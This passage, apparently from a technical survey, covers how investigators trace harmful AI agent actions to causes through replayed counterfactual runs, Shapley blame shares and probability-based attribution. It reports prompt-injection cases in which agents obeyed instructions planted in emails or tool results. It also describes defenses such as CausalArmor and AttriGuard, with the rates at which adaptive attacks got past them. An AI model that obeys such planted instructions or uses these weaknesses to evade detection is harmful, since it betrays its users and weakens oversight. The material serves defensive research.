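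CausalFlow also predicts the results of some reruns instead of carrying them out. For programming problems it executes the changed code, but for web searches and medical browsing a language model predicts whether the changed run would have succeeded. The paper is inconsistent about which procedure it used for arithmetic problems. Overall, CausalFlow repaired 42.7% of 1,299 failures. A manual check of 30 repairs on each of the two browsing tasks supported most of the predictions. But the model that proposed the repairs could see the correct answer, and hiding it lowered the repair rate on the search questions by 21 percentage points, from 21.9%. The repairs on those questions therefore seem to show the effect of knowing the answer more than they show which step went wrong.

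*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) uses the rerun to revise the diagnosis. Its method picks a suspect step, tests it with a repair written for that diagnosis, and takes a change in the outcome as evidence for the final label. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), REFLECT inserts the repair as a message in the recorded conversation and includes two controls, a placebo and a repair at the wrong step. These are the right controls, but the method runs them at a temperature of 0.2 and the real repair at 0. Temperature sets how random the model's choices are, so the runs differ in randomness as well as in the repair.

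Even a genuine recovery may leave the original fault in place. In one of Luan and colleagues' tasks, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The pages they retrieved did not contain the data. On a rerun, the agents answered 30%, admitted that they were relying on general weather patterns, and passed because 30% was correct. A rerun of the supplier report could mislead a safety investigator in the same way if it ended safely only because the mail server was down.

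### Whether the restored episode behaves like the original

Every estimate so far depends on the restored episode recreating the situation the agent was in. Replay fidelity is the measured rate at which a restored episode behaves like the original when nothing is changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that a restored episode can behave differently from the original even when the snapshot appears perfect.

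In one experiment, researchers saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated tool-use environment. They replaced the language model with a fixed program, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment. The simulated tools failed at random, at a rate of either 5% or 20%. The restored snapshots matched the saved ones exactly when compared by a digital fingerprint of their contents, but the restored runs diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states at the 5% failure rate and 20 of the 24 at the 20% rate.

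The environment decided which tool calls would fail by reading from a stream of random numbers, and the snapshots did not record how far along the stream the live run had got. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, all 24 states matched the live run in both conditions.

Comparing restored copies with one another would not have exposed the fault. The five copies of each state agreed in all 24 cases because they all started from the same wrong position. A valid check compares a restored copy with something that doesn't come from the snapshot, such as the live run or a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions from the beginning.

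The final grade was the same in every run, so a test that compared only outcomes would have measured perfect fidelity. The divergence was harmless for that program because the program retried failed calls until they worked. A language model might instead give up after a failed call or try a riskier tool, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether the divergence would affect a model.

A fault of this kind could lead the investigator to blame the wrong step. Suppose the company's contact tool lists recently used names first, and the restored copy has lost that history, so the real auditor now comes first. The agent might then pick the wrong address only 10% of the time. Resampling step 2 would run the lookup again and give a harm rate of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Resampling step 3 would keep the recorded lookup result and give 0.20. The investigator would conclude that the lookup quadrupled the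 risk, when the difference came from the faulty copy.

How faithful a replay looks also depends on what the investigator compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. With the settings they could reconstruct, 42 runs matched the originals in printed text, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. When they ignored the printed text, 66 runs matched without the resets and 70 with them. Most of the mismatches were in the expiry text of login tokens, which did not affect the checked results of the recorded code. But a live agent reads that text and might react to it.

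Liu and Lu also found differences that all three checks missed. In one run that had passed them, the agent had logged in 20 times. One reconstruction gave it a new access token each time, and another gave it the same token throughout. In each reconstruction, they logged out with the current token and tried to create a playlist with the first token. It still worked in the reconstruction that had issued new tokens, but the app rejected it in the other. In a safety investigation, which step gets the blame could depend on whether the agent still had access after logging out.

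Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard. Anyone who claims that an agent acted as it did because of something in its history should restore the state, alter only that part of the history, and let the same agent continue. The report should also include a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored and reference runs. The kind of agreement depends on the claim:

- A claim about what would have happened in this particular run needs exact replay, with the same random events in both versions.
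- A claim about the chance of harm needs restored and live runs to have similar rates, within a margin chosen in advance.

Shah's claims are about the chance of harm, so they don't require exact replay. But showing that rates are similar takes many runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that showing equality within five percentage points would take roughly 1,500 effective pairs of runs in a related experiment, which they designed but did not run. They also found no measured certificate in the work on DoVer, REFLECT, CausalFlow or Causal Agent Replay. Shah's software can report how often replayed actions match the originals, but the paper gives no figure.

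Canale and Soulis came closer to exact replay by building their own fully deterministic environment. Before each intervention, the software repeats every recorded action and confirms that every tool result is byte-for-byte identical. A company investigating a real accident rarely has an environment like that.

### Tools with lasting effects and models that vary

Rerunning the supplier report twenty times from step 4 with a working email account would send the bank details to the outsider about eight more times. Shah uses simulated tools and leaves tools with real side effects out of scope.

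One safe approach is to stop each rerun when the agent proposes the email, and count the rerun as harmful if the draft contains bank details and an outsider's address. This works when the proposed action determines the outcome. It overstates the risk if, for example, a mail filter would have blocked the message.

When the harm depends on what happens after the action, the investigator needs a simulated tool that can respond to new requests, because recorded results cover only what the agent did the first time. If the agent now looks up a different contact, there is no recorded answer. Luan and colleagues return recorded results up to the chosen step, as long as each request matches the original, and then connect the agents to live tools. Live tools can respond differently than they did in the original run. In one case, Wikipedia had returned a normal answer the first time but returned an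 error for too many requests during the replay. The researchers' replays reproduced the same failure 80.78% of the time, compared with 67.97% for complete reruns. The advantage grew from about 10 percentage points when the replay reused only two or three recorded events to about 26 when it reused nine or more, so longer episodes benefit more.

Luan and colleagues obtained these figures with the model's temperature at 0, which should in principle make it choose the same words each time. But hosted models can still vary, Shah explains, because small rounding differences depend on how the provider groups requests, and some current models don't let the user set a temperature. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a hosted model at a temperature of 1, and the responses differed in all four comparisons. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched.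 Four comparisons are too few to estimate how often responses differ, but they show that using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same response.

Exact replay may therefore be impossible with a hosted model. The investigator can still estimate harm rates, since these average over random choices, but only while the same model remains available. If the provider has updated the model since the accident, the reruns will measure the new version's harm rates instead.

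A company that wants to rerun incidents has to prepare before they happen. The ordinary logs published with Who&When were not enough for Ma and colleagues, who had to run the tasks again and save a checkpoint at every step. Recording can also change the agent's behavior. When Bonagiri and colleagues made their agent write its arithmetic as separate, labelled steps, its accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 88.1% for a model that reasoned freely. Luan and colleagues avoid this problem by capturing the requests and responses that pass between the model and its tools, which leaves the agent's instructions unchanged.

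## Dividing blame among steps that cause harm together

Resampling one step at a time works when a single decision determined the outcome. The supplier report leaked because of two decisions: including the bank details at step 3 and using the wrong address at step 4. When harm requires two steps, the effects measured by resampling each step separately do not add up to the total harm.

### Why the single-step results do not add up

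The leak is certain if both recorded actions are kept. If the agent redraws only the attachment and the investigator then forces the recorded address, the chance of a leak falls to 0.50, so the attachment seems to account for 0.50. If the agent keeps the attachment and redraws only the address, the chance falls to 0.40, so the address seems to account for 0.60. These shares add up to 1.10, but redrawing both actions lowers the chance by only 0.80, from 1 to 0.20.

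Working in the other direction assigns too little blame in total. When the agent redraws both choices, the chance of a leak is 0.20. Putting back only the recorded attachment raises it to 0.40, and putting back only the recorded address instead raises it to 0.50. These increases, 0.20 and 0.30, add up to 0.50.

Forced corrections overcount even more. Leaving out the bank details prevents the leak completely, and so does using the auditor's address. Each step therefore looks fully responsible, and the two shares add up to twice the harm.

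### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share a team's earnings among its members, avoids both errors. The investigator starts with every step redrawn, then restores the recorded actions one at a time and measures how much the harm rises with each. A step's Shapley value is the average rise from restoring its action, taken over all possible orders of restoring the steps.

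Let v(S) be the chance of harm when the steps in a set S keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws the rest. With n steps in total, the share of step i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out step i. The second bracket is the rise from restoring step i after the steps in S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly those steps come before it.

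In the supplier report, v is 0.20 with neither step held, 0.40 with step 3 held, 0.50 with step 4 held, and 1.00 with both held.

| Order of restoring | Rise from step 3 | Rise from step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3, then step 4 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Step 4, then step 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The shares add up to 0.80, the amount to be explained. This property, called efficiency, always holds: φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all steps and ∅ is the empty set. The other four steps get nothing because restoring them never changes the chance of a leak.

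*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) lists four properties that together single out the Shapley value. One is efficiency, which means the shares add up to the total being divided. Under the other three, a step that never makes a difference gets zero, two steps that always make the same difference as each other get equal shares, and if an outcome is a weighted sum of two others, each step's share is the same weighted sum of its shares for those two.

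The average is also steadier than a before-and-after comparison. If the agent picks the wrong address in only 1% of runs, the before-and-after difference for step 3 is close to zero, but its Shapley share is still about 0.25. This is because in half the orders the wrong address is already in place, and the attachment then raises the chance of harm from 0.5 to 1.

### When either step would have been enough

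In the two-route leak, where the agent both emailed the report to the outsider and shared it through an online folder, single-step tests give each action a score of zero. The Shapley calculation compares taking each action with leaving it out. Starting with both left out, whichever action is added back first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. Averaging over both orders gives each action 1/2, which matches its degree of responsibility.

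*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) tested this with simulated payment agents that lose money when messages between financial systems go missing or arrive late. The agents follow fixed scripts rather than using a language model, so every replay is exact. Sharma planted faults in episodes that had gone well, including 70 episodes where either of two faults alone was enough to cause the loss. Repairing one message at a time never identified a cause in those 70, while Shapley values always did. Both methods succeeded in the 126 episodes where the loss required two faults together, since repairing either one prevented it.

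In 27.8% of 320 episodes with no planted faults and with losses traceable to messages, the effects of individual repairs did not add up to the total effect. In 5.6% of the episodes, every repair scored zero when made alone. These rates depend on how the simulator generates faults, so they do not measure how often real agents' harms have joint or redundant causes.

Sharma also tried a simpler method, which looks for the smallest set of messages that removes the loss when they are repaired together. It needed 2.3 replays per episode, compared with 280.1 for Shapley values, and its repairs removed all of the loss. A developer who only wants to stop a harm from recurring may not need shares of blame. But in the original supplier report, this method could stop at the attachment and miss the second fault.

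### Estimating the shares

Shah's Causal Agent Replay estimates Shapley values by sampling orders. The software picks a random order, restores the recorded actions one by one in that order, and reruns the episode several times at each stage to estimate the harm rate. It pairs each order with its reverse to reduce noise, and stops when it reaches a set budget. Shah rejects saving reruns by reusing a harm rate when the same combination recurs, because this would make the confidence intervals too narrow, or by cutting an order short, because this could skip a decisive late step.

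Shah checked the estimator on a synthetic three-step model in which harm occurs only if two particular steps both go wrong. The true total is 0.91, which implies that each of these two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn (1 − 0.3² = 0.91) and has a true share of 0.455. The estimator returned shares of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, with a sum of 0.909.

The match between 0.909 and 0.91 is weak evidence that the right steps got the credit, because within any order the rises add up to the total however they are divided. The near-equal split and the near-zero share for the harmless step are more informative. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah validated the software only on two synthetic models. Tests on those models can't show how well the estimator works on a real agent, where replays may not be fully faithful.

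It would also take many reruns. A 64-step episode has 2⁶⁴ combinations of held and redrawn steps, far too many to try. Sampling 100 orderings of the steps, with 20 reruns per combination, takes 100 × 64 × 20 = 128,000 reruns, a hundred times as many as resampling each step in turn. Discarding every step that shows no effect by itself would reduce that number, but in the two-route leak it would discard both the email and the shared folder.

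Even with two steps, small differences between shares are hard to detect. The gap between 0.35 and 0.45 comes entirely from the gap between v = 0.40 and v = 0.50. With 20 reruns of each combination, step 3's estimated share would equal or exceed step 4's nearly a third of the time. The investigator would need about 390 reruns of each combination to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

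Sampling takes much less computation when the agent doesn't have to make new decisions. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) divided responsibility for events such as runaway inflation and market crashes in simulations run by language-model agents. For each combination of actions, they kept the actions in that combination and replaced the rest with safe actions chosen by experts. Four agents acting over five time steps produce 20 actions and about a million combinations, few enough to compute the exact shares for comparison. Estimates from 1,000 samples typically had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact shares, where 1 means the two sets of shares are proportional. With 10 samples, the average similarity ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, depending on the model and simulation. These results confirm that the sampling converges, but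 not that the shares identify what a developer should fix.

Their results suggest that early steps can matter a lot. For four of the five models in the economic simulation, the actions that brought the risk to 90% of the crisis threshold were complete, on average, with more than 60% of the run left. In the market and social-network simulations, most of the risk arose much closer to the event.

A different approach estimates shares of blame from existing logs, without rerunning every combination. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did this for task failures in the Who&When dataset. It used Shapley values to rank agents, then ranked steps in a separate stage using a causal graph inferred from features of the log. The full method found 36.2% of the labelled steps in the short runs and 18.2% in the long ones,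 and removing the Shapley values lowered the first figure by 11.7 points. These figures are imprecise because only a tenth of the dataset, about 18 runs, was held out for testing.

A log also records only the combination of choices that happened. Every other value of v must come from a model of how the agents affect one another, and the shares of blame can be no more accurate than that model. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their model has limitations when agents' actions feed back on one another or when several agents fail together, which is when a method for dividing blame would be most useful.

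### How the comparison changes the split

The shares of 0.35 and 0.45 compare the recorded actions with what the same agent usually does. The approach of Tang and colleagues would instead compare them with safe actions: leaving out the bank details at step 3, using the auditor's address at step 4, and asking before sending at step 5. The leak then requires all three recorded actions, so each step gets 1/3. Step 5's share rises from 0 to 1/3 even though the episode is the same.

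Redrawing has a particular weakness for safety work, because it assigns no blame to an unsafe action that the agent always takes. If the agent always included bank details, restoring step 3 would never change anything, so its share would be 0 and step 4 would get all of the remaining 0.60. Comparison with a safe action would still reveal the habit, but somebody has to decide what the safe action was.

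The division of blame also depends on which causes are considered. Sharma ran a method that could change only the agent's actions, and it attributed to the agent $114,383.40 of losses that faulty messages had caused. Similarly, if a faulty contact tool had listed the outsider as the auditor, dividing blame only among the agent's steps would blame the agent for the tool's error.

Some combinations may also make little sense. If the agent redraws step 4 and asks the employee which J. Marsh to use, holding step 5 fixed forces it to send a draft with no address. Frye and colleagues list unrealistic combinations among the known shortcomings of Shapley values, along with the failure to account for cause and effect.

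A proposed variant averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Applying it strictly to the supplier report's timeline leaves only one order, which gives 0.20 to step 3 and 0.60 to step 4. In the two-route leak, the email or the shared folder, whichever came first, would get all the blame for releasing the data.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) notes that people tend to blame the root cause, which is an argument for respecting time order. But when harm needs several steps together, respecting time order favors the last one. With safe actions as the comparison, step 5 would get a share of 1 and the enabling step would get 0. The split also depends on accidents of timing. The agent chose the attachment and the address independently, yet whichever it chose second gets the larger share. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen,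 Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) reports several cases where this time-ordered variant gives counter-intuitive and arguably incorrect results. For an incident report, it is safer to give the ordinary Shapley shares alongside the values of v, so that readers can see the information lost in averaging.

### Properties that no rule can combine

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, examined how to divide blame among agents whose joint performance falls short of the best possible. They proved that no rule can meet all of these requirements:

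- The blame adds up to the shortfall.
- Agents that contribute equally get equal blame.
- An agent that contributes nothing gets none.
- An agent never gets more blame for switching to a choice that improves the result, with the others' choices unchanged.

The proof uses two agents that each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns nothing if both choose 0. It earns 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. Every other pair of choices earns 0.9. If both choose 0, either could have earned the team 2 by choosing 2, so they split the shortfall of 2 equally and each gets a blame of 1. If the first agent chooses 1 instead and the second still chooses 0, the team earns 0.9 and the shortfall is 1.1. The second agent can no longer improve the result by itself and adds nothing to what the first could achieve, so the first gets all the blame. Its blame rises from 1 to 1.1 even though its new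 choice earns the team more.

Shapley values meet the first three requirements but not the last. Blaming each agent for the improvement it could have made alone meets the last, but, as with the single-step tests, the blame may not add up to the full shortfall. The paper proposes a compromise that usually assigns blame for less than the full shortfall and satisfies a weaker version of the last requirement.

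The theorem is about agents' average performance rather than the steps of one episode. But the example has only one round of choices, so two steps can have the same problem if the investigator compares each with the best available alternative. Anyone who uses Shapley values as training penalties should therefore check that a safer choice never receives a larger penalty.

### Causal shares and fault

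Step 3's share of the blame is 0.35 whether or not the auditor needed the bank details. If the auditor needed them, the agent did nothing wrong at that step, and a training penalty of 0.35 would discourage the agent from doing its job.

Enabling steps can even get the largest share of the blame. Suppose the attachment is a third candidate in the two-route leak, and we compare it with a version that leaves out the bank details. The attachment completes the leak whenever at least one route is already in place, which happens in four of the six possible orders. It therefore gets 2/3 of the blame, while the email and the shared folder get 1/6 each. Its share is largest because both routes depended on it, and the share would be the same even if including the details was entirely proper.

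Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic illustrate the difference with a collision between two drivers. One runs a stop sign but could have done nothing to avoid the crash. The other obeys the speed limit but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. The law-abiding driver gets more blame under a rule based only on consequences, while the driver who ran the stop sign gets the blame under a rule based on duties.

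A share of blame also doesn't show how a step caused harm. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separate a step's effect through later decisions from its effect through the state of the world. In their simulated hospital case, a different treatment at step 10 would have given a failed course of care an 82% chance of success. They attribute 45.6% of that effect to how the clinician and an AI assistant would have acted afterwards, and the rest to changes in the patient's condition.

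In the supplier report, step 3 affected the outcome only through the contents of the file, because including the bank details did not change how the agent chose the address.

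## Measuring which parts of the history led to the harmful action

Dividing blame by rerunning an episode can take thousands of runs, and each needs a working copy of the agent's tools. A less demanding method is to explain why the agent took one particular action, rather than what caused the outcome. The investigator keeps that action fixed and measures how likely the model was to produce it when shown different parts of the earlier record. This doesn't require restoring the environment, because the model only scores existing text, but it does require token probabilities, which are the chances the model gives to each successive word fragment.

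### Adding and removing parts of the record

Divide the record before the action into components c₁, …, cₙ. A component can be an instruction, a stored memory or a whole step. If the action y consists of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, its log-probability given a history h is

log p(y | h) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | h, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

A value of 0 means the model was certain to write exactly this action, and lower values mean it was less likely to.

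Incremental attribution reveals the record one component at a time and credits each with the rise it brings, which *The Why Behind the Action* calls the temporal gain:

gᵢ = log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ) − log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁).

Leave-one-out attribution starts from the full record and measures the fall when one component is missing:

dᵢ = log p(y | all components) − log p(y | all components except cᵢ).

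Some researchers divide dᵢ by the number of tokens in the action, which does not change how the components rank.

Suppose we want to explain step 4 in the supplier report example, where the agent addresses the draft to the outsider. The log-probabilities in the table are invented, except for the final value, −0.9, which matches the 40% chance of picking the wrong address. The starting value, −30.0, is the log-probability of this action given only the developer's general instructions.

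| Component | Log-probability once added | Incremental score | Log-probability if removed | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | −25.0 | 5.0 | −8.9 | 8.0 |
| Step 1: folder listing | −25.0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Step 2: contact lookup | −3.9 | 21.1 | −22.9 | 22.0 |
| Step 3: attachment | −0.9 | 3.0 | −3.9 | 3.0 |

Both methods rank the lookup first, which makes sense because the model could hardly have guessed the outsider's address. Step 3 also gets the same score from both methods. This always happens with the last component, since removing it leaves the same history as stopping just before it.

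The score of 3.0 for step 3 is misleading, because including the bank details did not affect the choice of address. The agent normally builds the attachment before it addresses the draft, so before step 3 it had only a 2% chance of writing the outsider's address next and a 3% chance of writing the auditor's. After step 3, the chances were 40% and 60%. Step 3 made the agent more likely to write an address next, but it raised both chances by the same factor.

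Scoring the difference between the two addresses' log-probabilities would reduce step 3's score to zero. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* makes a similar comparison between the recorded action and an alternative that lacks the detail the auditor asked about. It then calculates how sensitive the difference is to each token in the history, and favours tokens related to the question. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass through a model, while leave-one-out takes about 41 forward passes on the same records.

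### Finding the sentence

A step can contain pages of text, so *The Why Behind the Action* adds a search within the components that have the largest gains. It gives each sentence s two scores, using the history up to and including its component:

- Drop is the fall in the action's log-probability when s is removed.
- Hold is the log-probability given s alone, minus the log-probability given that whole history.

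The method adds the scores together. The whole-history term cancels, so the sum compares the sentence alone with the rest of the history. In the supplier report, the outsider's entry in the lookup result should score highly.

The researchers built eight cases, using Llama-3.1-70B both as the agent and to compute the scores. In the safety case, a user asked the agent to read an email about a project. The email contained an instruction to send the user's address data to a stranger, and the agent obeyed. The temporal gain was highest for the email, and the top-scoring sentence was the planted instruction. In a case without an attacker, an assistant set up to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user described how an expensive laptop had paid for itself.

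Five people marked the sentences they thought had contributed to the harmful action, and the researchers kept only those that all five chose. The combined score ranked one of these sentences first in 93.75% of tests, compared with 81.25% for leave-one-out. These percentages are consistent with a total of 16 tests, which would make the difference two tests. They measure only the search within a component that the first stage had already selected, not how often that stage selects the right component.

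### Results on 1,351 episodes

Chen and colleagues tested both methods at the level of components, using their own labels, which name a primary cause and a chain of contributing parts. The episodes come from three sets of security tests. AgentDojo, which hides attackers' instructions in tool results, supplied 640 episodes. Agent3Sigma Stage supplied 496 conversations in which an attack can build up over several turns, and Agent3Sigma Canary supplied 215 runs with real tools and files. The action to explain is unsafe in 532 episodes, serves the user's task in 409, and is a refusal in 410.

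A language model drafted the labels. Fixed rules checked, for example, that the cause came before the action, and a model then reviewed whether the label fitted the definitions. Labels that failed went back to a model for repair. Chen and colleagues mention human review in their introduction, but the procedure they describe includes only these automatic checks. The results therefore show how well the scores match the causes a model identified from the record. No reruns confirmed that the labelled causes had changed the agent's behaviour.

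The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each method ranked the labelled cause first.

| Action explained | Episodes scored | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1 | 54.1 |
| Unsafe action, cause immediately before it | 189 | 41.3 | 85.2 |
| Unsafe action, cause further back | 342 | 30.1 | 36.8 |
| Action serving the user's task | 409 | 62.1 | 37.2 |
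| Refusal | 409 | 15.4 | 69.7 |

For unsafe actions, the incremental method did no better than a rule that always names the component just before the action, which would have been right 35.6% of the time. Leave-one-out did much better overall, but most of its lead over the incremental method came from cases the rule gets right. When the cause was further back, the lead was less than seven points.

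The incremental method sometimes outperformed leave-one-out. On Canary's unsafe actions, it ranked the cause first in 36.8% of cases, compared with 32.5% for leave-one-out. It also did better on actions that served the user's task. In 117 of those episodes, both methods scored 100% because almost nothing came before the action except the user's instruction. In the other 292, the incremental method scored 46.9% and leave-one-out scored 12.0%.

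Chen and colleagues measured the percentage of labelled parts that appeared among a method's top three, for the attack chains (the attacker's influence) and the execution chains (the agent's own steps).

| Source | Attack chain, incremental | Attack chain, leave-one-out | Execution chain, incremental | Execution chain, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0 | 23.3 | 42.0 | 80.4 |
| Stage | 46.9 | 21.4 | 26.1 | 63.5 |
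| Canary | 62.5 | 29.2 | 66.0 | 89.7 |

Averaged over all the episodes with chains, leave-one-out recovered 77% of the execution chains and 23% of the attack chains. The incremental method recovered 42% and 37%, respectively. The execution figure is more relevant to enabling steps, which are the agent's own actions. The 77% is encouraging, but the test is lenient because the chains average about one and a half parts and the unsafe AgentDojo episodes average only nine components. With eight candidates, three random picks would recover 38% of a chain on average. The Canary figures for attack chains come from only 12 episodes.

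The incremental method did far worse on another benchmark. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* includes 1,041 test questions about runs by GPT-4.1, such as which policy governed an action or where a value came from. Only some of the questions concern unsafe behaviour. The incremental method ranked the right source first in 25.9%, 6.5% or 0.1% of cases, depending on which of three small models computed the scores. Leave-one-out ranked it first in 32.5% to 45.2% of cases, and the contrast method in 37.8% to 57.3%.

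Combining the contrast rankings from all three models, with a language model to settle disagreements, raised accuracy to 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 60.4% by reading the record and answering the question. The probability-based system was faster, at about 7 seconds per question compared with 14 for Claude, but it was not much more accurate.

### Causes hidden by later steps

Leave-one-out removes a component but keeps everything that followed from it. Suppose the supplier-report agent had noted the outsider's address in its reasoning after the lookup. Removing either the lookup or the note alone would then change little, because the other would still contain the address. Both could score close to zero, just as the email and the shared folder each fail the but-for test in the two-route leak.

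This is a likely reason for the drop from 85.2% to 36.8%. The more steps between a cause and the action, the more chances the agent has to repeat or act on what the cause supplied. Chen and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the steps in between include plausible rival causes, but they tested neither explanation.

A step can also affect the outcome by changing what the agent does next. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) describes a synthetic model in which an agent retrieves some information and a later tool call usually copies it. In the analysed run, changing the retrieval moves the outcome by 0.50 if the tool call can respond, but by only 0.25 if the tool call stays as recorded. Leave-one-out keeps all later steps as recorded, so it misses the influence that passed through them. A step that mattered only because of what it led the agent to do next could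 get a score of zero.

Question-answering experiments, where researchers can control which facts are duplicated, confirm that copies of a fact make its source's influence harder to detect. In *One Fact, Many Places (2026)*, models answered questions about long documents. When the fact in the labelled source also appeared elsewhere in the input, 76% to 94% of correct answers stayed correct after that source was hidden.

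The model's own memory can also act as a copy of the information. *Cited but Unused (2026)* used leave-one-out to tell whether a claim came from the supplied text. Across six models, leave-one-out had an AUROC between 0.541 and 0.667, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, trained a simple scorer to predict leave-one-out results from a model's attention, the weights that determine how much it uses each part of its input. On 20 of 24 models, the scorer was better than leave-one-out at finding the evidence that people had marked. The two methods performed about equally when removing one passage could change the answer, but the scorer did better when the evidence was duplicated or the model could answer without the text. However, people had marked what was relevant to the question, which may differ from what influenced the model.

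Incremental attribution instead gives most of the credit to whichever copy came first. That would be right for the lookup and the note, but wrong if the agent had ignored an early mention of an address and acted on a later one.

A remedy that takes more computation is to remove many random sets of components and fit a linear model to the results, as ContextCite does. On the GPT-4.1 runs, ContextCite did better than leave-one-out with two of the three scoring models and worse with the third. It ranked the right source first in at most 42.4% of cases.

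### Histories the model would never see

Removing a component can also produce a record that makes no sense. Without the employee's request, the supplier-report agent appears to be preparing an email that nobody asked for. The action's log-probability falls by 8.0 in the example, but this drop mostly reflects the missing task and does not show that the request favoured the outsider over the auditor. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models (2026)* describes the same problem in question answering, where removing the question disrupts the answer regardless of the evidence, so the question can receive overwhelming credit.

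Chen and colleagues treat a tool call and its result as a single component, so no result appears without its call. Mahale resamples the step instead of removing it, so the replacement is an action the agent might have taken. But a plausible replacement can still be inconsistent with the later steps if those stay fixed. In Mahale's model, when resampling changed the retrieval, the agent would have made the recorded tool call only about 10% of the time.

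The incremental method uses only histories that the agent really had, but it scores the action at points where the agent would not yet have taken it. This is why step 3 received a score of 3.0.

### When the acting model is closed

Many companies sell access to a model without the token probabilities that these methods need. In those cases, researchers use a smaller open model to score the action. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (*CausalArmor*, 2026) did this for agents running on Gemini 3 Pro and found that using open models with more than 12 billion parameters stopped nearly all the attacks they tested.

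A stand-in model that works well as an alarm may still give the wrong explanation of a particular decision. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, some stand-ins located the labelled source better than the acting model's own probabilities did, even though they agreed less with that model about what to do. This helps with tracing an address back through the record, but it suggests that the scores partly measure which text fits the action, which any competent model can judge, rather than what led the acting model to take it. An incident report based on a stand-in should say which stand-in model produced the result.

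### Catching injected instructions

The main safety use so far is defending against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email or web page. When an agent proposes an action such as sending or deleting, CausalArmor computes leave-one-out scores for the user's request and for each tool result. If a tool result scores higher than the request, a language model strips the instructions from that result, the software blanks out the agent's later reasoning, and the agent chooses again.

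In a test where the attacker adapted to the conversation, this defense cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. The agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. Blanking out the reasoning mattered because the agent could already have copied the attacker's aim into its plan. Without the blanking, the average attack success rate across the experiments rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

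*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does not need token probabilities. It weakens any instructions in the outside text, while trying to keep the facts, and then has the same model choose again at the same step. If the original tool call disappears or changes substantially, AttriGuard treats that call as a probable result of injection. None of the fixed attacks succeeded, but attackers who knew the defence and could keep adjusting their text succeeded 6.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

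### Influence without fault

A tool result can properly determine part of an action. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. The agent may have to look up her account number, and that number then influences the transfer without making it less authorised.

They built 24 such cases and scored them with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure. Moving the needed value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result made the same authorised action look more like an attack in all 24. The average shift was 1.18 with one scoring model and 1.01 with another. Replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one, such as paying someone else, shifted the score by only 0.53 and 0.46. With the threshold set so that no authorised action raised an alarm, the measure missed 75% of the unauthorised actions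 with the first model and 62.5% with the second.

The supplier report would set off the same alarm, because the lookup scores 22.0 and the employee's request scores 8.0. But the alarm would probably also go off if the agent had picked the real auditor, whose address came from the lookup too. The address did come from step 2, as the scores indicate, but the fault was at step 4. Finding that fault requires a rule or a judgement about what the agent should have done.

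These scores also cannot show that the attachment doubled the chance of a leak. Once the investigator removed the effect of timing, the bank details would get no credit for either the address or the sending. Treating step 3 as the action to explain would help show why the agent included the bank details, but measuring how much they added to the risk still requires reruns that continue to the outcome.

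## Training a model to score every step

Reruns show how each step changed the risk, but the investigator has to repeat them for every new episode. A process reward model moves that work to training. Its developers collect scored steps from many episodes and train it to predict the scores. It can then score every step of a new episode from the record alone. Almost all the evidence on how well this works comes from task failures.

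### What a score can mean

A process reward model reads the task and the record up to step t, and outputs a number qₜ between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, qₜ is the probability that step t is correct. Each training step has a label yₜ, which is 1 if the step was correct and 0 if not, and training reduces the loss

L = −Σₜ [yₜ log qₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − qₜ)].

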